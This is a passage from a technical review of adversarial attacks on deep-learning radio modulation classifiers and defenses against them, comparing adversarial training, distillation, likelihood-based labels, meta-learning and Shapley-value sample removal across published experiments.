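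### How often must an attacker strike?

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many signals arrive with a perturbation. Let p be that share, c the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs, and g the robust accuracy it gains. Overall accuracy rises if p · g is greater than (1 − p) · c, which means

p > c / (c + g)

For the ResNet under the 20 dB attack this is 24.7 / (24.7 + 14.8), or about 0.63. For VT-CNN2 it is 8.0 / (8.0 + 20.0), or about 0.29. The same calculation for the other columns gives these break-even shares for the networks trained at 20 dB:

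| Attack | ResNet | ResNet, noise | VT-CNN2 | VT-CNN2, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 dB | 0.72 | never | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 20 dB | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 15 dB | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

In these conditions, adversarial training lowers a ResNet's overall accuracy unless an attacker perturbs well over half of the signals it receives. VT-CNN2 benefits from adversarial training even when a low share of signals is perturbed, but this matters only for a receiver that cannot run the ResNet. With the 20 dB attack and no added noise, the undefended ResNet is more accurate than the adversarially trained VT-CNN2 until the perturbed share, p, reaches 0.76, and the adversarially trained ResNet overtakes both well before that.

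The calculation weights every error equally, but a jammer may leave routine traffic alone and perturb the one transmission that matters. If one signal in ten carries a 20 dB perturbation, adversarial training is worthwhile for the ResNet once a mistake on those signals is about 15 times as harmful as a mistake on the others, and for VT-CNN2 once it is 3.6 times as harmful. A military receiver could plausibly meet either condition, but a spectrum monitor that keeps statistics on band usage is much less likely to.

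### Labels that allow for doubt

Part of the loss in clean accuracy seems to come from the training labels. An ordinary label for a 64-QAM signal gives that scheme a probability of 1, even if noise has made 16-QAM just as likely. A perturbation makes the true scheme even harder to recognize, but adversarial training still pushes the classifier toward complete certainty.

Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification*, replaced these labels with calculated probabilities. They simulated their own signals, so they knew the noise power σ² and could work out how well each scheme M explained the received symbols r₁ to r_T:

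likelihood of M ∝ Πₜ (1/|M|) Σⱼ exp(−‖rₜ − sⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here sⱼ runs over the |M| permitted points of the scheme. A symbol contributes a large factor if it is close to a permitted point and a factor near zero if it is far from all of them. The method requires knowledge of the channel only during training, after which the network classifies signals by itself. The formula doesn't apply to six of the 20 schemes, so these kept their ordinary labels.

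In one study, researchers trained a ResNet on signals at SNRs from −6 to 18 dB and used seven-step PGD at an SPR of 20 dB in both training and testing.

| Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.87 | 19.51 |
| Adversarial, ordinary labels | 57.36 | 54.71 |
| Adversarial, without signals whose label the likelihood contradicts | 64.50 | 58.44 |
| Adversarial, likelihood labels | 67.01 | 59.44 |

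The likelihood labels recovered almost 10 of the 28.5 points of clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, and robust accuracy rose as well. That lowers the break-even share from 0.45 to 0.32. The improvement shrank when Maroto and colleagues added fading, which varies the signal's strength and phase. With fading, the likelihood labels raised clean accuracy only from 50.74 to 54.10 percent, while robust accuracy stayed at about 47 percent. Results with ordinary labels varied by two or three points between runs, so the gain on fading channels is barely larger than that variation.

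### Classifiers for small devices

A battery-powered sensor may have room only for a small network, which can benefit less from adversarial training. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues trained two transformers, networks that divide the signal into segments and learn how much weight to give the other segments when processing each one. The large one had about 802,000 parameters and the compact one 231,000. At an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of −30 dB, where the perturbation is too weak to matter much, the large transformer was 86.3 percent accurate under PGD and the compact one 78.8 percent. At a PNR of −10 dB, equivalent to an SPR of about 20 dB, their accuracies fell to 63.1 and 50.79 percent, so the difference grew from 7.5 to 12.3 percentage points.

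To reduce it, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues trained the compact network to imitate the large one's attention pattern on perturbed signals. This is a form of distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from a larger "teacher". Under PGD attack, the student's accuracy was about 13 points higher than with plain adversarial training, which put it level with its teacher.

Distillation helps even if the teacher was not trained on adversarial examples. Baishya and Manoj (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Distilled and Pruned Deep Learning-based Wireless Classifiers*, trained VT-CNN2 to match the output probabilities of a network more than three times its size. For a third version, they also pruned the distilled network by setting 96.5 percent of the weights in its largest layer to zero. They then adversarially trained all three versions. To reduce computation, they generated half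 of the perturbed signals with PGD and half with the faster FGSM, and froze the largest layer, which left about 126,000 of 2.83 million parameters to train.

| VT-CNN2 version | Clean accuracy before | After | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.31 | 66.98 | 6.33 |
| Distilled | 77.97 | 75.61 | 2.36 |
| Distilled and pruned | 77.07 | 73.41 | 3.66 |

These figures are for RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. Under PGD at a PNR of 0 dB, a very strong attack with an SPR of about 10 dB, both distilled versions scored about 20 points higher than the standard one after the same training. The distilled network did better against PGD after training on a mixture of the two attacks than after training on PGD alone. Baishya and Manoj suggest that the network learns more from perturbations in different gradient directions.

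In *Adversarial Attacking and Defensing Modulation Recognition with Deep Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues reverse these steps. They adversarially train a complex teacher, then distill it into a simple network similar to VT-CNN2. The student's label for a perturbed signal gives most of the weight to the correct scheme and divides the rest according to the teacher's probabilities for the wrong ones. On RML2016.10b, a larger relative of RML2016.10a with ten schemes, plain adversarial training reduced the simple network's clean accuracy at an SNR of 10 dB from 86.5 to 83.1 percent and raised its accuracy under PGD from 27.4 to 75.9 percent. Distillation gave 85.2 percent clean accuracy and 80.8 percent under PGD. The paper also introduces a stronger attack, which restarts PGD-like steps with fresh momentum. Under this attack, the distilled network was 80.0 percent accurate, compared with 18.5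 percent for the undefended network. As in the likelihood experiment, labels that give some weight to the wrong schemes improved both clean and robust accuracy.

### Hybrid signal adversarial training

Zhao and colleagues also kept the cost small, by changing both the data and the loss. Their hybrid signal adversarial training blends random pairs of training signals,

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

and asks the network for both labels in the same proportions. In radio terms, x̃ is what a receiver would pick up if two transmissions overlapped. The blends give the network far more material to learn from, which adversarial training seems to need. They may also discourage it from memorizing irrelevant detail. To test this, Zhao and colleagues froze each trained network and had a small add-on network learn 10,000 random labels from its internal features. The add-on got 81 percent of them right with ordinary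 training, 94 percent with adversarial training and 78 percent with adversarial training on blended signals. A high score is bad here, because random labels can be learned only from details that say nothing about modulation.

The new loss is

max(0, 1 + largest wrong score − correct score)

and falls to zero only when the correct scheme wins by a margin of at least 1. Zhao and colleagues tested the combination on Panoradio HF, a dataset of 18 shortwave transmission modes at SNRs from −10 to 25 dB, with 2,048 samples per signal.

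| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.28 | 19.84 | 4.87 | 4.04 |
| Adversarial, FGSM | 84.22 | 51.63 | 10.24 | 8.91 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 86.48 | 56.29 | 42.27 | 41.99 |
| Hybrid | 90.67 | 61.51 | 51.57 | 48.70 |

The English version of the paper's abstract reports an average robustness gain of 7.07 percent and a clean accuracy loss of 1.61 percent, both relative to traditional adversarial training. The table shows that only the robustness gain uses that baseline. Robust accuracy, averaged over the three attacks, was 7.07 points higher than with ordinary PGD training. Clean accuracy was 1.61 points lower than with no defense but 4.19 points higher than with ordinary PGD training, so the result is better than the English abstract implies. Both changes to the training method contributed. Without the blending, clean accuracy was 84.84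 percent and accuracy under 20-step PGD was 40.65 percent. With blending but the usual cross-entropy loss, they were 88.23 and 43.63 percent. The full method added only eight seconds per epoch to PGD training.

Some classes lost more than the average. With adversarial training, the network's precision fell from 91 to 75 percent on 45-baud RTTY, a radio teletype mode, and from 86 to 76 percent on the 50-baud version. The two differ only in speed, so these drops look like a milder form of the confusion between 16-QAM and 64-QAM.

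The paper doesn't specify which loss its PGD test attack used. If it used the margin loss, the 48.70 percent accuracy under attack may be too high, because that loss and its gradient are zero once the correct scheme leads by more than 1, which leaves the attack no direction to move in. This clearly didn't block the attack on the undefended network, which was trained with the same loss, since PGD cut its accuracy to about 4 percent. But adversarial training may widen the margins, and a test with a loss like Croce and Hein's would show whether the 48.70 percent is too high.

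### Why the costs differ so much

The drop in clean accuracy ranges from less than 2 points to more than 28. The table lists the experiments that report accuracy under PGD both before and after the defense.

| Experiment | Schemes | SNR | Clean | Attacked | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeAMC*, ResNet | 24 | −20 to 30 dB | 60.8 → 36.1 | 17.7 → 32.5 | 0.63 |
| *SafeAMC*, VT-CNN2 | 24 | −20 to 30 dB | 45.2 → 37.2 | 5.1 → 25.1 | 0.29 |
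| Maroto and colleagues, 2022, ordinary labels | 20 | −6 to 18 dB | 85.9 → 57.4 | 19.5 → 54.7 | 0.45 |
| Zhao and colleagues, ordinary PGD training | 18 | −10 to 25 dB | 92.3 → 86.5 | 4.0 → 42.0 | 0.13 |
| Zhao and colleagues, hybrid | 18 | −10 to 25 dB | 92.3 → 90.7 | 4.0 → 48.7 | 0.03 |
| Zhang, Ma and colleagues, without distillation | 10 | 10 dB | 86.5 → 83.1 | 27.4 → 75.9 | 0.07 |

Very noisy signals lower the accuracies in the *SafeAMC* rows, since two-fifths of the SNR range in RML2018.01A lies below 0 dB, but they can't explain the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. At −20 dB no network classifies many signals correctly with or without the defense, so including these signals makes the average loss smaller. The 2022 experiment left out everything below −6 dB, and the ResNet lost even more points.

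The choice of schemes matters more. RML2018.01A includes dense constellations such as 128-QAM and 256-QAM, whose points are so close together that a classifier has to rely on small details that a perturbation can alter. In *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) ran the same 20 dB attack against undefended VT-CNN2 networks on several datasets. Accuracy fell from 58.6 to 32.5 percent on RML2016.10a, but from 45.2 to 5.1 percent on RML2018.01A. On their own simulated signals, all at an SNR of 20 dB, it fell from 100 to 4.8 percent with 16 digital schemes and from 100 to 48.5 percent with only four. More recent work also suggests that the dataset matters. Liu and colleagues used only the signals in RML2018.01A with an SNR of 10 dB, and their figures imply a clean accuracy of about 63.5 percent after adversarial training. The original classifier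 got 80.4 percent on clean signals after light denoising, so adversarial training probably lowered clean accuracy by at least 17 points, even with no weak signals in the data.

Attack strength explains less of the difference between these results than one might expect. Liu and colleagues did train against a strong attack, with a limit of 0.16 on each I and Q value, which corresponds to an SPR of about 13 dB if their signals have unit average power. But Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested at a PNR of −6.5 dB, which at their SNR is an SPR of 16.5 dB. That attack is stronger than the 20 dB one in *SafeAMC*, and their network lost only 3.4 points. The strength of the attack in Zhao and colleagues' hybrid study is harder to compare because they state its limits in absolute units and don't give the signal power.

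The loss function may matter as much as the data. The experiments with small drops in clean accuracy, including Baishya and Manoj's, all kept clean signals in training. *SafeAMC* and the 2022 experiment trained on perturbed signals alone, and their ResNets lost about 25 and 28 points. Since the experiments with small drops also used easier sets of schemes, these results can't separate the two explanations. Retraining the *SafeAMC* ResNet on RML2018.01A with half of the loss on clean signals would show how much of its 24.7-point drop comes from leaving them out.

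## When can a small perturbation turn one modulation into another?

An attack is supposed to change the classifier's answer without changing the signal's modulation, but with enough power it changes both. If a jammer shifts every symbol of a 16-QAM transmission onto a point of the 64-QAM constellation, the receiver picks up a 64-QAM signal, and "64-QAM" is a correct answer. A classifier that still answered "16-QAM" would also have to answer "16-QAM" for genuine 64-QAM transmissions. No defense can overcome this limit, so we need to know how much power the jammer needs to reach it.

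### The maximum likelihood classifier

The standard for deciding whether a perturbation has changed a signal must not depend on the network under test. Human judgment is the standard for images, but radio signals can be judged by calculation, using the maximum likelihood classifier. It picks the scheme with the highest likelihood for the received symbols. This doesn't automatically favor dense constellations, because each symbol's likelihood is an average over all of a scheme's points. 64-QAM has a point near almost any received symbol, but it spreads its probability over four times as many points as 16-QAM.

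If every scheme is equally common and the receiver knows the channel, no other classifier makes fewer errors on unattacked signals. Ozdemir, Varshney and colleagues (2012), in *Asymptotic Properties of Likelihood Based Linear Modulation Classification Systems*, proved that its error rate falls to zero as the number of symbols grows, whatever the SNR. Each symbol r adds, on average, this much evidence for the true scheme over a rival:

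D = E[log p(r | true scheme) − log p(r | rival)]

D is positive whenever the two constellations differ, but noise can make it tiny, and then the classifier needs a very long signal. In the reported simulations, errors fell more slowly at 0 dB than at 6 dB.

Besides the channel, the maximum likelihood classifier requires the carrier frequency, phase and symbol rate (*Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning*, 2026). *Computationally Efficient Modulation Level Classification Based on Probability Distribution Distance Functions* (Urriza, Rebeiz and colleagues, 2010) found it very sensitive to errors in the SNR estimate. It is also not necessarily the best classifier under attack. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows that even for two simple Gaussian classes, the best decision rule can depend on the attacker's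 strength. The classifier is therefore a reference for what a received signal most resembles and for how well a network could do without an attacker.

### From 16-QAM to 64-QAM

Scale both constellations to an average power of 1. In each of I and Q, 16-QAM then has levels at ±1/√10 and ±3/√10, and 64-QAM has levels at ±1, ±3, ±5 and ±7 divided by √42. Suppose the attacker moves each 16-QAM level to one of its two neighboring 64-QAM levels, chosen with equal probability. The negative levels mirror the positive ones:

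| 16-QAM level | 64-QAM neighbors | Shifts | Squared shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3162 | 0.1543 and 0.4629 | 0.1619 and 0.1467 | 0.0262 and 0.0215 |
| 0.9487 | 0.7715 and 1.0801 | 0.1772 and 0.1314 | 0.0314 and 0.0173 |

All eight 64-QAM levels now occur equally often, so the result is a uniform 64-QAM signal. The mean of the four squared shifts is 0.0241, or 0.0482 for I and Q together. The perturbation therefore has just under 5 percent of the signal's power, which gives an SPR of 10 log₁₀(1/0.0482), or 13.2 dB. No other mapping to a uniform 64-QAM signal of the same power needs less perturbation power, because this one keeps the levels in order.

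A transmitter can do this to its own signal on purpose. *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion* (2026) proposes hiding a link's modulation from an eavesdropper by mapping each symbol at random to symbols of a higher-order scheme. In the example above, the intended receiver could still decode the message because every shifted symbol stays on the right side of the 16-QAM decision boundaries. But the smallest distance to a boundary drops from 0.316 to 0.139, which reduces noise tolerance by about 7 dB.

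An attacker who perturbs signals of both schemes needs even less power. Bhagoji and colleagues start from a simple observation: if the attacker can turn two signals from different classes into the same input, any classifier gets at most one of them right. The attacker can move each 16-QAM symbol halfway to its 64-QAM partner and each 64-QAM symbol halfway back. Halving the shifts divides the power by four, so the two schemes merge at an SPR of 19.2 dB. The same calculation for other pairs, with the constellations rotated to suit the attacker, gives these values:

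| Pair | SPR to turn the first into the second | SPR to merge them halfway |
|---|---|---|
| BPSK and QPSK | 2.3 dB | 8.3 dB |
| QPSK and 16-QAM | 6.8 dB | 12.8 dB |
| 16-QAM and 64-QAM | 13.2 dB | 19.2 dB |
| 64-QAM and 256-QAM | 19.3 dB | 25.3 dB |

RML2018.01A contains both 64-QAM and 256-QAM. Under a 20 dB attack, no classifier can be right more than half the time on that pair, even without noise. This partly explains why accuracies on the dataset are so low under attack.

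### Noise and short signals

When a signal is noisy and contains only a few symbols, a weaker perturbation is enough to make modulation schemes hard to distinguish, and sometimes no perturbation is needed. Urriza and colleagues compared methods for distinguishing 4-, 16- and 64-QAM using 50 symbols, and most reached full accuracy only above an SNR of about 17 dB. O'Shea and colleagues report that windows in the first RadioML data contained only 8 to 16 symbols.

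Even in such short windows, an 8PSK signal rarely uses only QPSK points by chance. If the symbols are random, this happens once in 128 windows of 8 symbols and once in 32,768 windows of 16, so noise must cause most of the confusion between the two. *Deep Learning Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2022) compared 14 networks, and every one confused some 16-QAM and 64-QAM signals without an attack. The paper attributes this to overlapping constellation points. At equal average power, no points of the two schemes coincide, so the overlap must come from noise and other distortion. A larger training set slightly reduced the confusion in most of the networks, so some of it was avoidable.

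A 20 dB attack on both schemes leaves only a small difference between them, which noise can obscure. Paired 16-QAM and 64-QAM symbols start about 0.220 apart. Each can move by 0.100, which leaves about 0.0195 per pair, or a total distance d of 0.078 over 16 symbols (0.0195 × √16). At an SNR of 18 dB after the receiver's filter, the noise in each of I and Q has a standard deviation σ of 0.089. For two Gaussian distributions, Bhagoji and colleagues showed that the lowest possible error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds d/(2σ). Here that is about 33 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If the limit applies to each I and Q value separately, as in *SafeAMC*, the attacker cannot use the power as efficiently, and the minimum error is about 25 percent. The calculation assumes the classifier knows which two symbol sequences to compare, so a real classifier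 would do worse.

### Why adversarial training merged the two schemes

One *SafeAMC* network could no longer tell 16-QAM from 64-QAM and behaved like a constant classifier on the pair, even at SNRs of 0 dB and above. Maroto and colleagues suspected that the 20 dB perturbations used in training had changed the signal's class. A 20 dB perturbation has only about a fifth of the power needed to turn a noiseless 16-QAM signal into a 64-QAM one, so this explanation is too strong if taken literally. But attacking both schemes, combined with noise and short windows, makes them nearly indistinguishable.

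That explains the errors under attack better than those on clean signals. With little noise and attacks weaker than 13.2 dB, a classifier could label symbols "16-QAM" only when they are very close to the 16-QAM points, and label everything else in the pair "64-QAM". It would correctly classify all clean signals and the attacked 64-QAM signals. But once the two schemes merge under attack, this classifier does no better on the *SafeAMC* objective than one that always gives the same label, because both get half of the attacked signals right and the objective excludes clean ones.

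Robustness does harm when it extends to perturbations powerful enough to turn one class into another. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) demonstrated this with handwritten digits. The study used a model proven to classify 87 percent of test images correctly under any perturbation up to a stated size. The researchers altered digits within that size so that people read them as different digits. The model's labels matched the human readers' on 60 percent of images from an automated attack and on only 12 percent of those altered by hand. The proof was valid, but it covered perturbations that should have changed the model's answer.

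For radio, Maroto and colleagues propose that the permitted SPR should depend on the signal's modulation and on the other schemes the classifier has to recognize. In the table of pairs, an 18 dB attack is far too weak to merge BPSK with QPSK but strong enough to merge 16-QAM with 64-QAM. *A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space* (2025) also reports large differences between schemes in experiments. The two-tone scheme 2FSK was very resilient to attack, while a cross-shaped 32-QAM constellation remained misclassified under a strong attack even after an attempt to repair the signal with a generative model.

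Such limits would make scores fairer, but a real jammer can ignore them, and a receiver that needs to know what was transmitted is misled either way. Some errors would still count against the networks even under these limits. In an earlier test by Maroto and colleagues with only BPSK, QPSK, 16-QAM and 64-QAM, a 25 dB attack cut VT-CNN2's accuracy from 100 to 50 percent and the ResNet's to 39.3 percent. The signals had 1,024 samples and an SNR of 20 dB. The perturbation had about a quarter of the power needed to merge 16-QAM with 64-QAM, so most of the loss is probably due to a weakness of the networks.

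### Perturbations on the constellation diagram

The yardstick is also useful for inspecting what a network has learned. In plain Gaussian noise, the most efficient way to make a signal look like BPSK is to push each symbol toward the nearest BPSK point. If a network relies on the same evidence as the maximum likelihood classifier, a perturbation calculated from the network's gradient should move the symbols in roughly this way.

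With an ordinary VT-CNN2, Maroto and colleagues found only a very slight drift toward the BPSK points, and most symbols of a QPSK signal moved in the wrong direction. The network still classified the perturbed signal as BPSK. At 20 dB, a perturbation can move a QPSK symbol only about 13 percent of the way to a BPSK point, so the signal was still QPSK and the network misclassified it. With the adversarially trained network in *SafeAMC*, the shift toward the BPSK points was larger at the same perturbation power, probably because less of that power went into parts of the signal that the receiver's filter removes before the symbols are plotted.

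That network only partly matched maximum likelihood, since an ideal perturbation of the BPSK signal would have reduced the spread in I as well as in Q. Maroto and colleagues suggest that the network relied on Q because only BPSK and PAM4 (four amplitude levels along one line) have almost no Q component in their dataset. Measuring the angle between the calculated and ideal perturbations over thousands of signals would be a stronger test than judging two by eye, but it wouldn't establish that better features cause the robustness.

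### Training labels that follow the signal

Maroto and colleagues calculated the likelihood labels in their 2022 experiment from the perturbed signal, so the labels reflect any ambiguity that the attack creates. With f_M(r) as the likelihood of scheme M, the label should be

p(M | r) = f_M(r) / Σ_K f_K(r)

where the sum runs over all candidate schemes K. (The paper prints the logarithms of the likelihoods instead. When these are negative, that version would favor the least likely scheme, so it is probably a misprint.) The calculation treats the perturbation as a little extra Gaussian noise, with total power σ² + ε².

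These labels help even without adversarial training. On signals with only Gaussian noise, they raised clean accuracy from 85.87 to 86.59 percent and accuracy under a 20 dB PGD attack from 19.51 to 27.30 percent. With adversarial training, the gain over ordinary labels shrank somewhat when Maroto and colleagues also varied the transmitter's filter and the number of samples per symbol. In that setting, the labels raised clean accuracy from 59.61 to 66.27 percent and robust accuracy from 55.45 to 59.74 percent.

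The experiment on fading channels tested directly whether labels should change with the perturbation. The likelihood formula doesn't cover fading, so Maroto and colleagues removed the fading from each training signal, calculated a separate perturbation against the likelihood classifier and took the label from the perturbed signal. Taking the likelihood labels from the unperturbed signal instead lowered clean accuracy from 54.10 to 49.01 percent and robust accuracy from 46.94 to 45.07 percent, both below what ordinary labels achieved.

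Some loss of robust accuracy was unavoidable with this set of schemes, whatever the labels, because it included phase-shift keying (PSK) with up to 256 points. A perturbation 20.2 dB below the signal can turn 16-PSK into 32-PSK. Each further doubling of the number of points lowers the required perturbation by 6 dB, so 38.2 dB below the signal is enough to turn 128-PSK into 256-PSK. At the SNRs in the experiment, noise alone makes the densest of these schemes hard to tell apart.

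## Does adversarial training carry over to attacks and channels it was not trained on?

A classifier trained with PGD at an SPR of 20 dB is trained on perturbations from one method at one strength, but an attacker can use others. In experiments, protection usually carries over to a new attack that searches the same set of perturbations, provided the training attack was strong. It fades when the new attack uses more power or a different norm, and when the channel changes. These results support a weaker version of the claim by Bamdad, Owfi and Afghah (2025), in *Adaptive Meta-learning-based Adversarial Training for Robust Automatic Modulation Classification*, that a classifier trained on one attack "will still be defenseless against other adversarial attacks".

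### What makes an attack new

If PGD found the worst perturbation in the permitted region for every training signal, no other attack confined to that region could do more harm to those signals. A new attack can do more harm if the training attack is too weak to find the worst case, or if the new attack leaves the region.

Zhao and colleagues found that training on FGSM gave their network little protection against PGD, whereas training on PGD protected it against FGSM even better than training on FGSM did. Zhang, Ma and colleagues' distilled network barely lost accuracy when they switched the attack from PGD to their stronger version with momentum.

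An attack can also leave the region covered in training without using more power. An l-infinity limit of ε on 256 values permits an l2 norm of up to 16ε. An attacker with the same energy but no limit on individual values could shift a single value by 16ε, which is unlike anything in the training set. Training with an l2 limit of 16ε would cover every perturbation with up to that much energy, including all those within the l-infinity limit. However, the network would have to resist a larger set of perturbations, which may reduce clean accuracy more.

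Two common test attacks have no fixed power limit. DeepFool steps toward the nearest decision boundary, and the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The accuracy of the PGD-trained classifier tested by Liu and colleagues fell from about 63.5 percent on clean signals to 30.16 percent under DeepFool and 32.12 percent under C&W, while their denoiser kept accuracy just above 60 percent. They attribute the drop to the different constraints and objectives of these attacks. But they set the strength of both attacks by the number of steps, not by power, so the drop may simply be due to larger perturbations than those in training.

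Adversarial training protects less against attacks stronger than those used in training, but it still helps. In *SafeAMC*, VT-CNN2 trained at an SPR of 20 dB did worse under a stronger 15 dB attack than the version trained at 15 dB, but still much better than the undefended network.

In *Adversarial Robust ViT-based Automatic Modulation Recognition in Practical Deep Learning-based Wireless Systems* (2025), Li, Lin and colleagues trained a transformer against ten-step PGD and tested it against longer PGD runs, AutoAttack and C&W. This training improved accuracy under all of them, by apparently 21 to 63 points depending on the attack.

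### Learning to adapt from a few signals

No training set can include every attack, so Bamdad and colleagues prepare the network to learn new ones quickly. They use meta-learning, which trains on many small tasks in order to find a good starting point for the next one. Each task here is an attack method paired with a substitute network, on which the method calculates its perturbations. Training repeats four steps:

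1. Pick a task, add its perturbations to clean signals, and divide the results into a support set and a query set.
2. Copy the current weights θ and adapt the copy with a few gradient steps on the support set: θ′ = θ − α∇L_support(θ).
3. Calculate the loss of the adapted weights θ′ on the query set, which holds other signals under the same attack.
4. Update the original weights to reduce that loss: θ ← θ − β∇_θ L_query(θ′).

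After deployment, the receiver repeats only the second step, using whatever labeled signals it has from the new attack.

Step 4 is what separates this from ordinary adversarial training. It doesn't look for weights that classify attacked signals well immediately, but for weights that do so after a short adaptation. Because θ′ itself depends on θ, the gradient for one adaptation step is

∇_θ L_query(θ′) = (I − αH) ∇L_query, evaluated at θ′

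where I is the identity matrix and H holds the second derivatives of the support loss. This algorithm is called MAML. A cheaper version, FOMAML, leaves out the αH term. Another, Reptile, does without a query set and moves the original weights part of the way toward the adapted ones: θ ← θ + γ(θ′ − θ).

Bamdad and colleagues tested all three on RML2016.10a with VT-CNN2 as the classifier. They combined five attack methods with 11 substitute networks to make 55 tasks. The methods were FGSM, PGD, PGD with momentum, C&W, and the universal perturbation of Sadeghi and Larsson. They trained on 50 tasks and held out five. The table shows how many labeled signals from a new attack each classifier needed to reach roughly the same accuracy, and how long training took before and after deployment.

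| Training before deployment | Signals needed per scheme | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | none | 11.60 s |
| Clean signals | 60 | 412 s | 2.25 s |
| Adversarial, one attack | 30 | 418 s | 1.43 s |
| Meta-learning | 2 | 601 to 899 s | 0.41 to 0.42 s |

The paper's error-rate curves show MAML making the fewest errors with two signals per scheme (22 in total) and Reptile slightly ahead with ten. The meta-learned classifiers did better with no signals from the new attack than the conventionally trained ones did with ten per scheme.

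The held-out attacks were less new than this suggests. Each method appears in 11 of the 55 tasks, so setting five tasks aside cannot remove a method from training. Even if all five used PGD, the classifier would still have trained on PGD perturbations from six other networks. The experiment therefore tests a known method applied to a different substitute network. The attacks were also not adaptive, since they were transferred from networks trained on the same dataset. That makes the test grey-box, although the paper calls it black-box.

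Apart from its four steps, meta-learning also has an advantage in this comparison because its classifiers were trained on 50 attacks and the adversarially trained classifier on only one. Ordinary adversarial training on a mixture of the same 50 tasks would show how much of the gain comes from variety alone. The adversarially trained classifier may also have been weaker because its perturbations were probably prepared in advance. Its training took only about five seconds longer than clean training, far less extra time than PGD needs when it recalculates every perturbation for the current weights.

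Adaptation also requires labeled examples of the attacked signals. A cooperative transmitter can provide these by sending known signals, called pilots, but an eavesdropper trying to identify an opponent's modulation has no such labels. An attacker who knows the defense could also switch to another perturbation after the receiver adapts. The paper tests neither case, and it doesn't report accuracy on clean signals after meta-learning.

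### Removing samples that mislead the network

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, also use labeled signals from the current attack, but first to find out which parts of the input do the damage. Their tool is the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the I and Q values of a signal and the winnings are the probability that the network gives to the correct scheme. The Shapley value of input i is

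φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where n is the number of inputs, S runs over all sets of the other inputs, and f is the network's output when it has only those inputs. It is the average change in that probability from adding input i. A positive value means the input helps, and a negative one means it misleads the network.

With 256 inputs, there are 2²⁵⁵ sets to evaluate for each, so Dong and colleagues use an approximation. They take a random reference signal x′ and a random point on the line between x′ and the attacked signal x, multiply the network's gradient at that point by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and average over many draws. The defense then has three stages:

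1. A detector decides whether the signal has been attacked. Signals that look clean go straight to the original classifier.
2. For 330 labeled signals under the same attack, the receiver adds up the Shapley values at each of the 128 time positions. It then deletes the positions with the most negative totals from every attacked signal. It keeps some negative positions, because a sample that misleads the network about one scheme may help it recognize another.
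3. The classifier, adjusted for the shorter input, trains further on 2,000 attacked signals with the same positions removed.

Dong and colleagues used RML2016.10a signals with an SNR above 7 dB. They fine-tuned on perturbations with an l-infinity limit of 0.025 and tested at limits up to 0.1, which is 12 dB more power. Under BIM, an iterative attack almost identical to PGD, the defended network was about 15, 38, 49 and 51 points more accurate than the undefended one as the limit increased from 0.025 to 0.1. At 0.1, the gain was 25 points under FGSM and 34 under PGD. Conventional PGD training was competitive at its training strength but less stable above it. Under C&W, the defense beat the alternatives by more than 20 points, although for that test it was fine-tuned on C&W perturbations. Reducing the 330 labeled signals to 40 lowered accuracy by about 9 points at the highest strength and by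 almost nothing at the others. An earlier version of the method, in *Information Importance-Aware Defense against Adversarial Attack for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2024), improved accuracy by 15 to 20 percent.

The detector correctly passed about 97 percent of clean signals to the original classifier. For signals this strong, clean accuracy therefore drops by at most about 3 points, even if the fine-tuned network misclassifies every clean signal it receives by mistake. That is a much smaller loss than most of the adversarial training caused in the previous experiments, but it depends entirely on the detector.

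It is less clear whether using Shapley values to choose which samples to delete improves accuracy. Fine-tuning without deletion gave clearly lower accuracy, so deletion helps. But deleting any samples changes the network's input, which could disrupt a perturbation calculated for the original classifier. Deleting the same number of samples at random would be the natural control. The tests used only standard attacks, none of which targeted the whole pipeline. An adaptive attacker would look for a perturbation that the detector classifies as clean, because the signal would then go to the undefended network.

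### Suppressing fragile features inside the network

Other defenses leave the input unchanged and try to stop a perturbation from spreading through the network, which would in principle work against any attack. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues proposed one for a transformer in *Adversarial Robust Modulation Recognition Guided by Attention Mechanisms* (2025). During training, the method filters out features with low attention weights, on the theory that these may carry perturbations while the features that identify the modulation remain. They report high accuracy on benchmark datasets and, when the method is combined with adversarial training, effective resistance to several existing attacks.

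Success against existing attacks is weak evidence for this design. PGD alters whichever features raise the loss most, and these can include important ones. An attacker who knows about the filter can also add a term to the attack's loss that increases the attention weights of the perturbed features, so that the filter keeps them. If the filter makes hard selections, the gradient through a discarded feature is zero, and a standard attack may fail for the reasons Athalye and colleagues described.

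An information bottleneck makes the selection softer. The training loss rewards the network for keeping information about the label and penalizes it for keeping anything else about the input. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, did this at every intermediate layer:

loss = L + λ₁ Σⱼ HSIC(input, layer j) − λ₂ Σⱼ HSIC(label, layer j)

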